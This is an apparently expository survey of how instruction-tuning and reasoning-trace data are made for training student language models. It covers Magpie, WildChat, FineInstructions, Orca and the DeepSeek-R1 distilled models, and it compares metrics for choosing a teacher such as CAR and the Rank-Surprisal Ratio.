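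Magpie's questions reflect the model's training data, including its gaps. More than half of the questions from the 70B model were requests for information, and few required reasoning. One of the published reasoning examples is a slightly garbled version of a well-known puzzle about three switches and three light bulbs. To get more mathematics or programming questions, Xu and colleagues added a system prompt before the user's turn that described the model as an assistant for that subject. They used models with open weights because Magpie requires control over the raw template. Student models trained on Magpie data did well on judge-based benchmarks and less well on mathematics.

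### Questions from real users

Collected conversations contain instructions that people wrote for their own purposes. The responses still come from a model, so a developer can train a student on them directly. For *Vicuna* (2023), LMSYS gathered about 70,000 ShareGPT conversations through public interfaces, removed some inappropriate or low-quality ones and split long ones into segments. LMSYS released the model but had no plan to release the dataset. The users had chosen to let others read their conversations, but that is different from agreeing to their use as training data.

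WildChat was collected with clearer consent. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and users had to agree to data collection and then confirm separately that the researchers could publish their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about 1.04 million conversations in 68 languages. They used automatic tools to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details. These tools can miss some details, and a user's consent does not cover other people the user writes about.

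User messages in WildChat averaged 296 tokens, though a minority of very long ones raised the average. About 41% of the conversations had more than one turn. The messages also include vague requests such as "make a ceer model", switches between languages within a sentence, and sudden changes of subject, all of which a teacher model rarely writes unprompted. To measure the dataset's coverage, Zhao and colleagues trained copies of Llama-2-7B on the user messages from different datasets and measured how well each copy predicted the messages in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted the messages in ShareGPT and in Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset, better than any copy except those trained on these datasets themselves.

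But real users are not necessarily representative. In a sample of English conversations, 61.9% of the opening requests were for creative writing or help with it. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic, and most of the toxic ones were sexual. One prompt, copied from the internet to get around ChatGPT's restrictions, appears 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity attracted such use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that the free service, which required no account, may have drawn people from countries where ChatGPT is banned, and cites evidence that heavy users dominate the data.

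Later versions have a different kind of noise. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, found huge spikes in daily traffic in WildChat-4.8M, and much of that traffic was not conversation. The researchers removed 677,000 conversations from 3,099 anonymised internet addresses, an average of more than 200 per address, and restricted their analysis to the period before September 2024. Training on the raw data would give these few addresses a lot of weight.

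### FineInstructions

Even a million conversations contain far less text than is used in pretraining. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) combined user questions with ordinary documents to produce instruction data at the scale of pretraining. They gathered about 21.5 million queries from forums, search engines, chat logs (including WildChat) and existing datasets. After they filtered the queries, a small model turned about 18 million of them into templates by replacing specific details with labelled blanks. For each template, the model also described the kind of document that could fill the blanks and answer the question.

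A retrieval system matches each document with six suitable templates. Some of these apply to separate parts of the text, so that the questions do not all concern its opening. Another small model fills in the blanks in the templates and builds an answer, at least 80% of which must come directly from the document. To save computation, the model writes only the start and end of a long excerpt, and software copies the rest. Finally, a judge model scores each pair from 1 to 5, and pairs that score below 4 are discarded.

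In one published example, the template "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?" was paired with a message from a diabetes mailing list. This produced the question "what effects does diabetes have?", and the answer repeated the message's remarks about gum disease and dry mouth, including the spelling mistakes. Copying from documents reduces the risk that a model invents facts, but the answers are only as reliable as the documents.

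Patel and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on the pairs instead of the documents. They trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on equal numbers of tokens and tested them on MixEval, a selection of questions from academic benchmarks that a judge model marks against reference answers. On a corpus of 23 billion tokens, accuracy rose from 17.8% with the original documents to 31.7% with FineInstructions. On a corpus of 300 billion tokens, it rose from 24.0% to 33.0%.

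Some of this gain must come from format, because the models trained on plain documents had little practice in answering questions. The comparison with other synthetic data is more informative. An earlier method that also added questions and answers to the smaller corpus reached only 19.8%, and the best alternative on the larger one reached 27.1%. However, many of the questions in those datasets made sense only alongside the source document, whereas FineInstructions trained the model on questions that could be understood on their own, like those in the test. The experiment therefore supports the design as a whole but does not show how much the variety of the templates contributed.

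### How the methods compare

| Method | Difficulty | Variety | Cost | Human input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct and Alpaca | Mostly low | Stays close to the seeds | Up to $9.60 per 1,000 examples for Alpaca | 175 seed tasks |
| Evol-Instruct | Rises with each round and can become excessive | Depends on the starting set, with some rarer topics added | Three model calls per rewrite | A starting dataset and, in the original version, hand-written rewriting prompts |
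| Magpie | Mixed, with few reasoning tasks | Broad, but mostly requests for information | $0.12 to $1.10 per 1,000 examples | None beyond what went into the chat model |
| ShareGPT and WildChat | Mixed; mostly easy or moderate in ShareGPT | Natural wording and, in WildChat, many languages, but a skewed group of users | Running a free chatbot, or gathering public posts, plus cleaning | Users write every instruction |
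| FineInstructions | Mixed; complex templates are hard to match | 4.3 million templates behind about 1.08 billion instructions | Small models process every document | Millions of user queries and the documents themselves |

The evidence on variety is weaker than the evidence on cost. The Evol-Instruct, WildChat and Magpie papers each include a two-dimensional map of instructions on which their own dataset covers a larger area than the other datasets shown. These maps compress hundreds of dimensions into two, and they show differences in topic better than differences in what a task requires. Most of the difficulty ratings also come from language models, and Evol-Instruct's come from the same model that rewrote the instructions.

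Cost can also limit what a team collects. WildChat's researchers suspended its GPT-4 service for budget reasons, so it had no traffic from July to October 2023. Magpie avoids such expenses, but only because Meta had already trained its chat models on more than 10 million examples. Rewriting is the most direct of these methods for a developer who needs difficult tasks, and it works on instructions from any of the other sources.

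## Orca and after: training on explanations and reasoning traces

For Orca, a model introduced in 2023, Mukherjee and colleagues used existing questions and changed the form of the responses, whereas Evol-Instruct and Magpie supplied new questions. Student models trained on short answers tend to imitate their teacher's style without learning how it solves problems, so the Orca team had the teacher write out its reasoning. By 2025, researchers were building datasets in which a single response could be thousands of tokens long.

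### How Orca obtained its explanations

*A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how Orca's training data was made. The questions came from FLAN-v2, a public collection of academic language tasks with written instructions. With each question, the Orca team sent the teacher model a system message, which gave general directions on how to respond. One was "You must generate a detailed and long answer", and another asked for a step-by-step explanation fit for a five-year-old. ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote the responses, and the team trained a LLaMA model on them.

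Many academic tasks need only a one-word answer, such as "yes" or "positive", and without the system message a teacher might write nothing else. The questions were a weaker part of the design because FLAN's instructions come from templates, so they vary little and differ from what users ask. Orca 2, a successor from the same year, added mathematics and synthetic questions, used GPT-4 as its teacher, and trained the student to choose a suitable strategy for each task.

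According to the survey, this approach significantly improved how smaller models handle instructions that involve reasoning. But Orca differed from Alpaca in its questions and teachers as well as in the form of its responses, so its success doesn't show how much the explanations contributed.

Researchers had already trained small models on a teacher model's reasoning steps, usually for one task at a time. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) had a large model reason step by step, filtered the results and fine-tuned small models on the rest. It warned that a correct final answer does not guarantee correct reasoning, especially in multiple-choice questions, which are easy to guess. Poor steps could also make the small model perform worse. In *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models* (2022), GPT-2 Large did better on StrategyQA, a question-answering benchmark,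 when its training examples included supporting facts from human annotators. When GPT-3 wrote the facts, the score fell to 58.07, from 60.51 with no facts.

### One question, three responses

Suppose an instruction reads, "A baker fills 17 boxes with 6 rolls each and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did the baker make?" The table shows an invented response in each style, though real reasoning traces are usually much longer.

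| Style | Response |
|---|---|
| Short answer, as in Alpaca | The baker made 107 rolls. |
| Explanation trace, as in Orca | The boxes hold 17 × 6 = 102 rolls. Adding the 5 left over gives 102 + 5 = 107. The baker made 107 rolls. |
| Reasoning trace | I need the total. 10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so the boxes hold 102. Wait, are the 5 left-over rolls already in the boxes? No, so I add them, which makes 107. Check: 107 − 5 = 102, and 102 ÷ 6 = 17. The baker made 107 rolls. |

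Only "107" in the short answer depends on the calculation. The explanation trace also trains the student to predict the multiplication, its result of 102, and the addition that follows. The reasoning trace adds a way to split up the multiplication, a doubt about the wording and a check of the result.

Each of these steps is easier to predict than a final answer given without them. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so to write "107" immediately it has to solve the whole problem within that limit. Suppose the student gives "107" a probability of 0.15 in the short answer, a surprisal of 1.90. After "17 × 6 =" it might give "102" a probability of 0.80, and after "102 + 5 =" it might give "107" a probability of 0.98. The surprisals of these two results add up to 0.24.

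The student benefits from this only if it also writes steps when it answers new questions. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the student produces its own steps and then an answer, and the researchers score the answer. If $x$ is the question, $z$ a possible series of steps and $a$ an answer, the probability of ending with $a$ is

$$p_\theta(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p_\theta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(a \mid x, z)$$

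A student that always writes out the two steps above would get both right with a probability of 0.80 × 0.98, or about 0.78, instead of 0.15. But later steps build on earlier mistakes, so a student that writes 17 × 6 = 112 will probably answer 117.

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of intermediate text in a controlled setting by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A model trained on 500,000 mazes with only their solutions solved 10.0% of new mazes. A second model, trained on the same mazes with a full record of an A* search before each solution, solved 79.9%. A* is a standard algorithm that explores the most promising squares first.

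### Long traces and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models

An explanation trace presents a finished solution, while a reasoning trace also includes the search for it, wrong turns and all. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a teacher that writes reasoning traces. A base model attempted problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and software rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format, regardless of the steps. During this reinforcement learning, the model's responses grew longer, it checked its work more often, and its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, partly on more readable examples.

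To build a fine-tuning dataset, DeepSeek then sampled several responses to each reasoning problem from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. To the remaining 600,000 or so examples, it added about 200,000 on other subjects, such as writing and translation. The full set of 804,745 examples contains about 4.3 billion tokens, an average of 5,355 per example. That total is more than 400 times Alpaca's. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of creating the data at about $10,000, or roughly $12 per 1,000 examples. This is close to Alpaca's cost per example, but it excludes the far larger cost of training the teacher.

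The team fine-tuned six open models on this dataset, using SFT alone. The table also includes R1 itself and GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long trace before answering. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. All scores are percentages.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
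|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

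The smallest student did better than GPT-4o in mathematics and much worse in science and programming. Its base model had specialised in mathematics, so its mathematics scores are not due to the traces alone. Size also affects how well a student can use a trace. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave students part of a correct solution to finish. A model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time, compared with 91.9% for one with 4 billion.

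DeepSeek also trained the 32B student's base model using reinforcement learning without a teacher. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% when the same base model was trained on R1's traces.

A much smaller dataset can produce much of the gain. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 R1 traces raised its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 56.7%. Updating fewer than 5% of the model's parameters worked about as well as updating all of them, which suggested to Li and colleagues that the model was learning a pattern of reasoning and little new knowledge. If so, the individual steps in the traces might not need to be correct. Public collections such as OpenThoughts have since made long traces widely available.

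### Altering the traces

To find out, Li and colleagues took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, another open reasoning model, altered them in various ways, and fine-tuned the same 32B student on each version. The scores below are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the student before this training) | 54.2 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
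| Other traces, all with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 |

The paper gives the first average as 56.7, but its four listed scores average 54.2. Differences of a point or two mean little, because one AIME problem changes the average by 0.8 points.

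The last row is close to a direct comparison of reasoning traces with explanation traces. Its responses kept the worked solution and step-by-step explanation but left out the thinking that had led to them. The student did worse after training on these responses than before, while training on reasoning traces raised its score by 12 points. More examples of explanations therefore didn't help, at least for a model that could already explain its solutions.

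Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps has little effect. The digit experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the student could still learn correct arithmetic from the corrupted traces, or at least keep what it already knew. Suppose a digit in the original trace is 4. When the researchers replace 70% of digits at random, the 4 survives 30% of the time and is replaced by another 4 in 7% of cases. The student therefore sees a 4 in 37% of such places and each other digit in only 7%. SFT moves the student's probabilities towards these frequencies, so the correct digit can remain its most probable choice. When all digits are replaced, every digit is equally common and the traces no longer show which one is correct. This would explain why the score holds up at 70% and collapses at 100%.

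A wrong final answer is also a poor sign that the steps are wrong. *Shape of Thought* examined ten traces with wrong answers from Gemma-2-27B-IT and found only minor errors in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. In one of these four, the task was to count the ways of choosing four courses from six, including English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The teacher split the choices into overlapping cases and counted some choices twice, but still arrived at the correct total of 9.

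The same researchers then asked the teacher for completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and used them to fine-tune Gemma-2-2B. The student scored 12% on MATH-500 before any fine-tuning. It scored 23% after training on traces with correct answers, 19% after training on ordinary wrong-answer traces and 8% after training on the completely flawed ones. At the start of training, the student predicted the flawed traces about as well as the correct ones, so unfamiliar wording can't account for the drop. Correct answers mattered much more in Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach an exact target, than on MATH-500. The student solved 36% of the Countdown puzzles after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones.

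Systematic errors do the most damage to a student model. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, planted six kinds of realistic error in GSM8K's worked solutions, such as multiplying where the problem requires division. A third of the corrupted versions had faulty steps and the wrong answer that followed from them, a third had faulty steps and the correct answer, and a third had correct steps and a wrong answer. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B on 361 versions of the data and counted a test problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. The student solved 43.61% of test problems after training on correct solutions. When every training example was corrupted, the average was 13.80%, and the worst version scored close to zero. Each corrupted version repeated one kind of error, which gave the student a false rule to learn. *Shape of Thought*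 cites a similar result from 2024 by Havrilla and Iyer, who found that models tolerate many isolated miscalculations but few errors that spoil all the later steps.

Misra and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning, rewarding the students for correct answers, and the damage almost disappeared. Students trained on correct solutions reached 60.71%, and none of those trained on corrupted ones ended more than 1.83 points lower. After SFT on just eight three-line examples with false sums, such as "The sum of 655 and 115 is 26", the student reached 69.30%, compared with 35.00% without any SFT. Eight examples with true sums led to 60.93%, but the difference is more likely due to chance than to an advantage of false arithmetic. If a student will go on to reinforcement learning, the traces may need to teach only the format. However, this result comes from a single small model and one set of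 easy problems, and the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models had no reinforcement learning stage after SFT.

The maze experiments are harder to reconcile with the rest. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes with correct solutions, each preceded by the search record of a different maze. It solved 83.3% of new mazes, slightly more than a model trained on matching records. On another type of maze, it solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on matching records. When the researchers swapped only a small share of the records, accuracy fell. They infer that traces need to be consistent more than meaningful. The extra tokens may give the model room to compute the path, whatever those tokens contain. The swapped records were also internally coherent, unlike Li and colleagues' shuffled steps, and 500,000 examples with correct solutions gave the model plenty to learn from. The team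 reports largely similar results with Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, but the task was still path-finding, where the maze contains all the information the model needs.

For a developer who uses SFT alone on problems in ordinary language, the experiments favour coherent traces in which most steps are right. Scattered slips and wrong final answers lower scores by a few points, while disordered steps or a repeated error can remove the whole benefit. The phrase "Structure, not content" in Li and colleagues' title therefore overstates their results.

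### What longer responses cost

Students that learn from long traces also write long traces, which makes each answer more expensive to generate. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that on 366 competition mathematics problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% and used 711 tokens. Taking the most common of 16 GPT-4o answers to each problem used a similar number of tokens to R1 but barely improved GPT-4o's score, because the attempts were independent and could not correct one another.

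A student can also learn to write at length without becoming more accurate. Li and colleagues trained a student on reasoning traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted. It then wrote nine times as many tokens as before training and used words such as "wait" 45 times as often, but its average score fell slightly, to 53.5.

DeepSeek included brief responses to simple sums in R1's training data because easy questions rarely need much thought. Another model wrote these responses, using examples such as a three-sentence trace for 5 + 4. R1 uses fewer than 100 tokens on a question like 1 + 1 and more than 18,000 on the hardest competition problems.

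A trace may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. People chose the style of some passages in R1's traces that look like spontaneous thinking. Before the main reinforcement learning, human annotators rewrote some of the earlier model's traces in a more conversational tone, and a language model rewrote more of them in the same way. DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that begin by making sense of the problem and include reflection and checking. R1 learned from these examples, then generated the traces used to train its student models.

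The clearest evidence that a correct answer can come after invalid steps is from tasks in which software can check every step. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained a model only on valid traces for synthetic grade-school mathematics problems. An invalid trace preceded 0.5% of its correct answers on problems 15 operations deep, 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23. Those answers can't have been derived from the steps as written. Reinforcement learning can make such cases more common because it rewards only the answer. On one type of maze, it raised the accuracy of a model by Valmeekam and colleagues from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

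Ordinary language has no comparable checker, so nobody can measure as precisely how often a student model such as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B does the same. Developers who keep every trace with a correct final answer will also keep some invalid reasoning and train the next student on it.

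## Why the strongest model is not always the best teacher

In several large comparisons, students learned more from small teachers than from models many times larger, sometimes in the same family. These results contradict the assumption that the strongest available model makes the best teacher, which many developers have made since Self-Instruct's student improved when text-davinci-003 rewrote its training responses. In other experiments the stronger teacher won by a wide margin, so a teacher's ability matters, but other qualities do too.

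### The Larger Models' Paradox

In 2024, Xu and colleagues ran the first broad test. They gave the same 100,000 Magpie instructions to 19 open teacher models from six families, then fine-tuned five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each teacher's responses. They tested a twentieth teacher, GPT-4, separately. Each fine-tuned model, or student, is scored by the average of its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard. The table shows this average for some of the teachers. The last row is for a larger student, which they trained on responses from fewer teachers.

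| Student | Gemma-2 9B / 27B | Llama-3.1 70B / 405B | Qwen2 7B / 72B | Qwen2.5 7B / 32B / 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 5.4 / 4.7 | 2.8 / 2.4 | 3.4 / 2.3 | 5.0 / 4.3 / 5.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.9 / 11.5 | 6.6 / 6.5 | 6.1 / 4.4 | 9.0 / 7.8 / 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.8 / 9.1 | 5.4 / 5.2 | 5.5 / 4.2 | 8.2 / 7.6 / 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 / 14.9 | 11.4 / 10.6 | 11.2 / 8.6 | 16.1 / 15.8 / 18.8 |
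| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 13.6 / 12.1 | 7.1 / 7.7 | 6.9 / 6.6 | 10.2 / 10.7 / 15.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.6 / 25.2 | 18.0 / 16.0 | not tested | 22.3 / 22.0 / 30.3 |

Larger models are not always better teachers, a pattern Xu and colleagues call the Larger Models' Paradox. The 7B version of Qwen2 was a better teacher than the 72B version for all five student models, and the 9B version of Gemma-2 was better than the 27B version for four of the five. Yet automatic ratings of the teachers' responses rose with model size in almost every family.

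The pattern does not always hold. Qwen2.5-72B was a better teacher than its smaller relatives for five of the six students, and Gemma-2's reversal disappeared with the 8B student. Some of the gaps are also too small to mean much. When Xu and colleagues trained the 4B student on four random subsets of the data, its score varied between 12.5 and 13.4, and all but one of the gaps between the two Llama-3.1 teachers are smaller than that 0.9-point range.

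Two of the students did best when taught by their own instruction-tuned versions. Gemma-2-2B scored 12.9 after training on responses from Gemma-2-2b-it, and Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.8 with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. This suggests that students learn more easily from familiar text. But Qwen2-1.5B scored only 1.8 with its own instruction-tuned version, the second-worst result among its 19 teachers, so familiar responses are little use if they are also poor.

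GPT-4's result is less informative. With a different set of 100,000 instructions, the 4B student scored 5.7 after training on GPT-4's responses and about 16 after training on those of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Xu and colleagues suspect GPT-4's shorter responses caused the gap, since judges tend to prefer longer ones. They tested GPT-4 with only this student.

### Compatibility-Adjusted Reward

Xu and colleagues compare a large teacher to a university textbook in a primary school, which may be excellent but is too hard for the pupils. To predict which teacher will suit a given student, they defined the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward (CAR) of a dataset $D$ for a student with parameters $\theta$:

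$$\mathrm{CAR}(D, \theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta \, L(D, \theta)}$$

Here $r$ is the average score that the teacher's responses get from a reward model, which is trained to rate responses as people would. $L$ is the student's average loss on those responses before fine-tuning, so it is high when the text is unfamiliar. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Xu and colleagues set it to 3.

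If teacher A's responses have an average reward of 12 and a loss of 0.9, and teacher B's have a reward of 11 and a loss of 0.7, then A's CAR is 12/3.7, or 3.24, and B's is 11/3.1, or 3.55. B ranks higher despite its slightly worse responses. But this ranking depends on where the reward scale starts. Reward models typically learn from comparisons between responses, so only the differences between their scores have a clear meaning. If the same reward model rated everything 8 points lower, A would rank higher, with a CAR of 1.08 to B's 0.97.

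In practice, CAR adds little to the reward model. Xu and colleagues ranked the teachers by CAR and by the scores of the resulting students, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. CAR averaged 0.889 over the five students. The best reward model alone averaged 0.871, so it predicted most of the ranking without any information about the student, and it did slightly better than CAR for Llama-3.2-3B. With a weaker reward model, CAR's adjustment lowered the average from 0.804 to 0.798. The choice of reward model mattered much more, since the three they tried ranged from 0.566 to 0.871.

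These results all come from judge-based benchmarks. In *Tailoring the Curriculum*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested CAR on mathematics and common-sense questions with known answers. They trained eight students on 17 datasets for each of five tasks, using GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5-Pro as teachers. CAR's average correlation with accuracy was 0.465, compared with 0.450 and 0.555 for two reward models alone. Their own metric, which also takes the student's ability into account, reached 0.612, but its lead is partly a result of their searching for the formula that maximised this correlation.

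Huang and colleagues' findings about difficulty also do not fit the textbook comparison. They measured a student's ability by the probability it gave to 100 high-quality solutions. Weaker students gained most from good solutions that they found difficult, while stronger students did best with moderate difficulty. They suggest that weaker students mainly lack the ability to write a coherent chain of reasoning, which challenging examples can quickly activate, whereas very difficult examples may disrupt reasoning that already works in stronger students.

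### Eleven teachers of mathematics

Reasoning traces are a more demanding test, because the teachers write very differently and software can mark the final answers. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 reasoning models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems three times each. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned five base models on each teacher's traces and averaged the students' accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, including AIME 2024 and 2025.

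The table gives the results of six of the teachers with one student, Qwen-2.5-7B. Surprisal is the student's average per token before fine-tuning.

| Teacher | Teacher's own accuracy (%) | Tokens per trace | Surprisal | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 10,500 | 0.65 | 52.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 10,900 | 0.77 | 50.0 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 8,800 | 0.60 | 48.3 |
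| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 11,000 | 0.55 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 12,100 | 0.83 | 47.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 3,800 | 1.36 | 42.7 |

DeepSeek-R1 has more than 80 times as many parameters as Qwen-3-8B and solves more problems, but the student scored almost 5 points lower when trained on R1's traces than on Qwen-3-8B's. Magistral-Small is far less accurate than R1 but was about as good a teacher. Averaged over the five students, the rank correlation with student accuracy was 0.23 for the teacher's accuracy and 0.01 for its number of parameters. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1 for four of the five students, and the OpenThoughts team also preferred it to R1.

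Surprisal does not predict the results well either. The student did best with traces of moderate surprisal and worse with the most and least familiar ones. According to Yang and colleagues, very familiar traces contain mostly what the student could already have written, and very unfamiliar ones are too far from its usual patterns to learn from. A useful measure therefore has to rise with new information and fall with strangeness, but surprisal rises with both.

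### Deriving the Rank-Surprisal Ratio

Yang and colleagues separate the two by adding a token's rank, its position when all possible next tokens are sorted from most to least likely according to the student. A token can have a low probability and still rank near the top, because at some points in a text many continuations are reasonable and each gets only a small share of the probability. Such a token is informative, since the student would usually have written something else, but it is still among the student's leading candidates.

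The ratio of a token's rank to its surprisal is low when the token has a high surprisal but still ranks near the top. In a simulation, Yang and colleagues modelled a student's predictions as a mixture of a dominant pattern and a less common one. Tokens from the less common pattern had an average ratio of 1.30, compared with 1.69 for the dominant pattern and 2.23 for text that followed neither.

Averaging this ratio over a real trace does not work, because a token that the student is almost certain of has a surprisal close to zero and therefore an enormous ratio. Yang and colleagues solved this by weighting each token by its surprisal. The surprisals in the numerator then cancel:

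$$\frac{\sum_k s_k \cdot (r_k / s_k)}{\sum_k s_k} = \frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

One difficulty remains. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more, a single odd word can have a rank in the thousands and dominate the sum, although a student can hardly distinguish between ranks that low. The final formula therefore counts any rank above 100 as 100:

$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(r_k, 100)}{\sum_k s_k}$$

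This is the Rank-Surprisal Ratio (RSR), and lower values are better. The table works it out for an invented four-token extract from a trace.

| Token | Student's probability | Rank | Surprisal | Rank ÷ surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let | 0.10 | 3 | 2.30 | 1.3 |
| me | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 | about 100 |
| check | 0.15 | 2 | 1.90 | 1.1 |
| this | 0.20 | 2 | 1.61 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 8 | 5.82 | |

The simple average of the last column is about 26, almost entirely because of "me". The RSR is 8/5.82, or 1.37.

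For comparison, one of GPT-OSS-20B's traces contains the words "Check no extra trick". For Qwen-2.5-7B, these four tokens have ranks of 153, 504, 18 and 1,414 and a total surprisal of 32.5. With each rank capped at 100, the ranks add up to 318 and the RSR is 9.8. A very predictable phrase scores almost as badly, since four tokens that each have a probability of 0.9 and a rank of 1 give 4/0.42, or 9.5. Whole traces mix such passages, so their values are closer together. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the six teachers in the earlier table range from 2.89 for Qwen-3-8B to 3.83 for GPT-OSS-20B.

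### How much of the ratio is about fit

RSR's rank correlation with the students' accuracy averaged 0.86 in absolute value (a lower RSR is better). Surprisal alone reached 0.49, rank alone 0.59 and trace length 0.53. Calculating the ratio for 5,000 traces and a 7B student took less than an hour on one GPU, while fine-tuning that student took about seven hours on eight GPUs. A sample of 200 traces per teacher predicted the results just as well.

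However, the correlation for each student is calculated from only 11 teachers, and it depends on the limit for ranks. With a limit of 50 instead of 100, the average correlation falls to 0.70, and with 500 it is 0.82. Much of what RSR measures also seems unrelated to the student. When Yang and colleagues used Qwen-3-14B's probabilities to calculate RSR for all five students, the correlation was still 0.785. In another test, they used RSR to choose one of six teachers for each student. This led them to choose Qwen-3-30B-Thinking all five times, and it was the best choice for three of the students.

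RSR was more useful for choosing individual traces. For each problem, Yang and colleagues took the trace with the lowest RSR from a pool of 33, three from each teacher. Four of the five students did better with these traces than with those of any single teacher. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, reached 53.2%, compared with 45.7% with traces picked at random from the pool. The students' selections still had much in common, since QwQ-32B supplied the largest share for every student, between 45% and 77%.

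Trace length may explain part of the ranking more simply. GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus were the three worst teachers for four of the five students. They wrote traces of about 2,600 to 3,800 tokens, while the other eight teachers averaged at least 8,800. The shorter traces use unfamiliar, clipped phrasing, and they probably also leave out intermediate steps that a student needs. Either could explain the poor results, and the experiment does not separate them.

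### When the stronger teacher wins

Stronger teachers have also produced much better students than weaker ones. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a student that writes proofs for Verus, a tool that checks whether a Rust program meets its specification. The student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, trained first on 6.9 million short verified programs, then on 4,557 long traces in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on harder proofs. Given 100 attempts at each of 560 tasks from real software, it solved 39%. When o4-mini, a weaker model from OpenAI, wrote the traces instead, the student solved 15%.

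It had also solved 15% before training on any traces, so o4-mini's traces did not help. With several rounds of debugging, it solved 49% after training on Sonnet's traces, 22% after training on o4-mini's and 20% with no traces.

Sonnet's advantage may come partly from the amount of data. The researchers kept a trace only if Verus accepted the finished proof. On the same 560 tasks, Sonnet solved 46% and o4-mini 15%, so o4-mini probably produced fewer usable traces, and mostly for easier problems. o4-mini's logs may also have contained less reasoning, since OpenAI provides only summaries of its models' thinking. The researchers had found Sonnet's logs particularly detailed.

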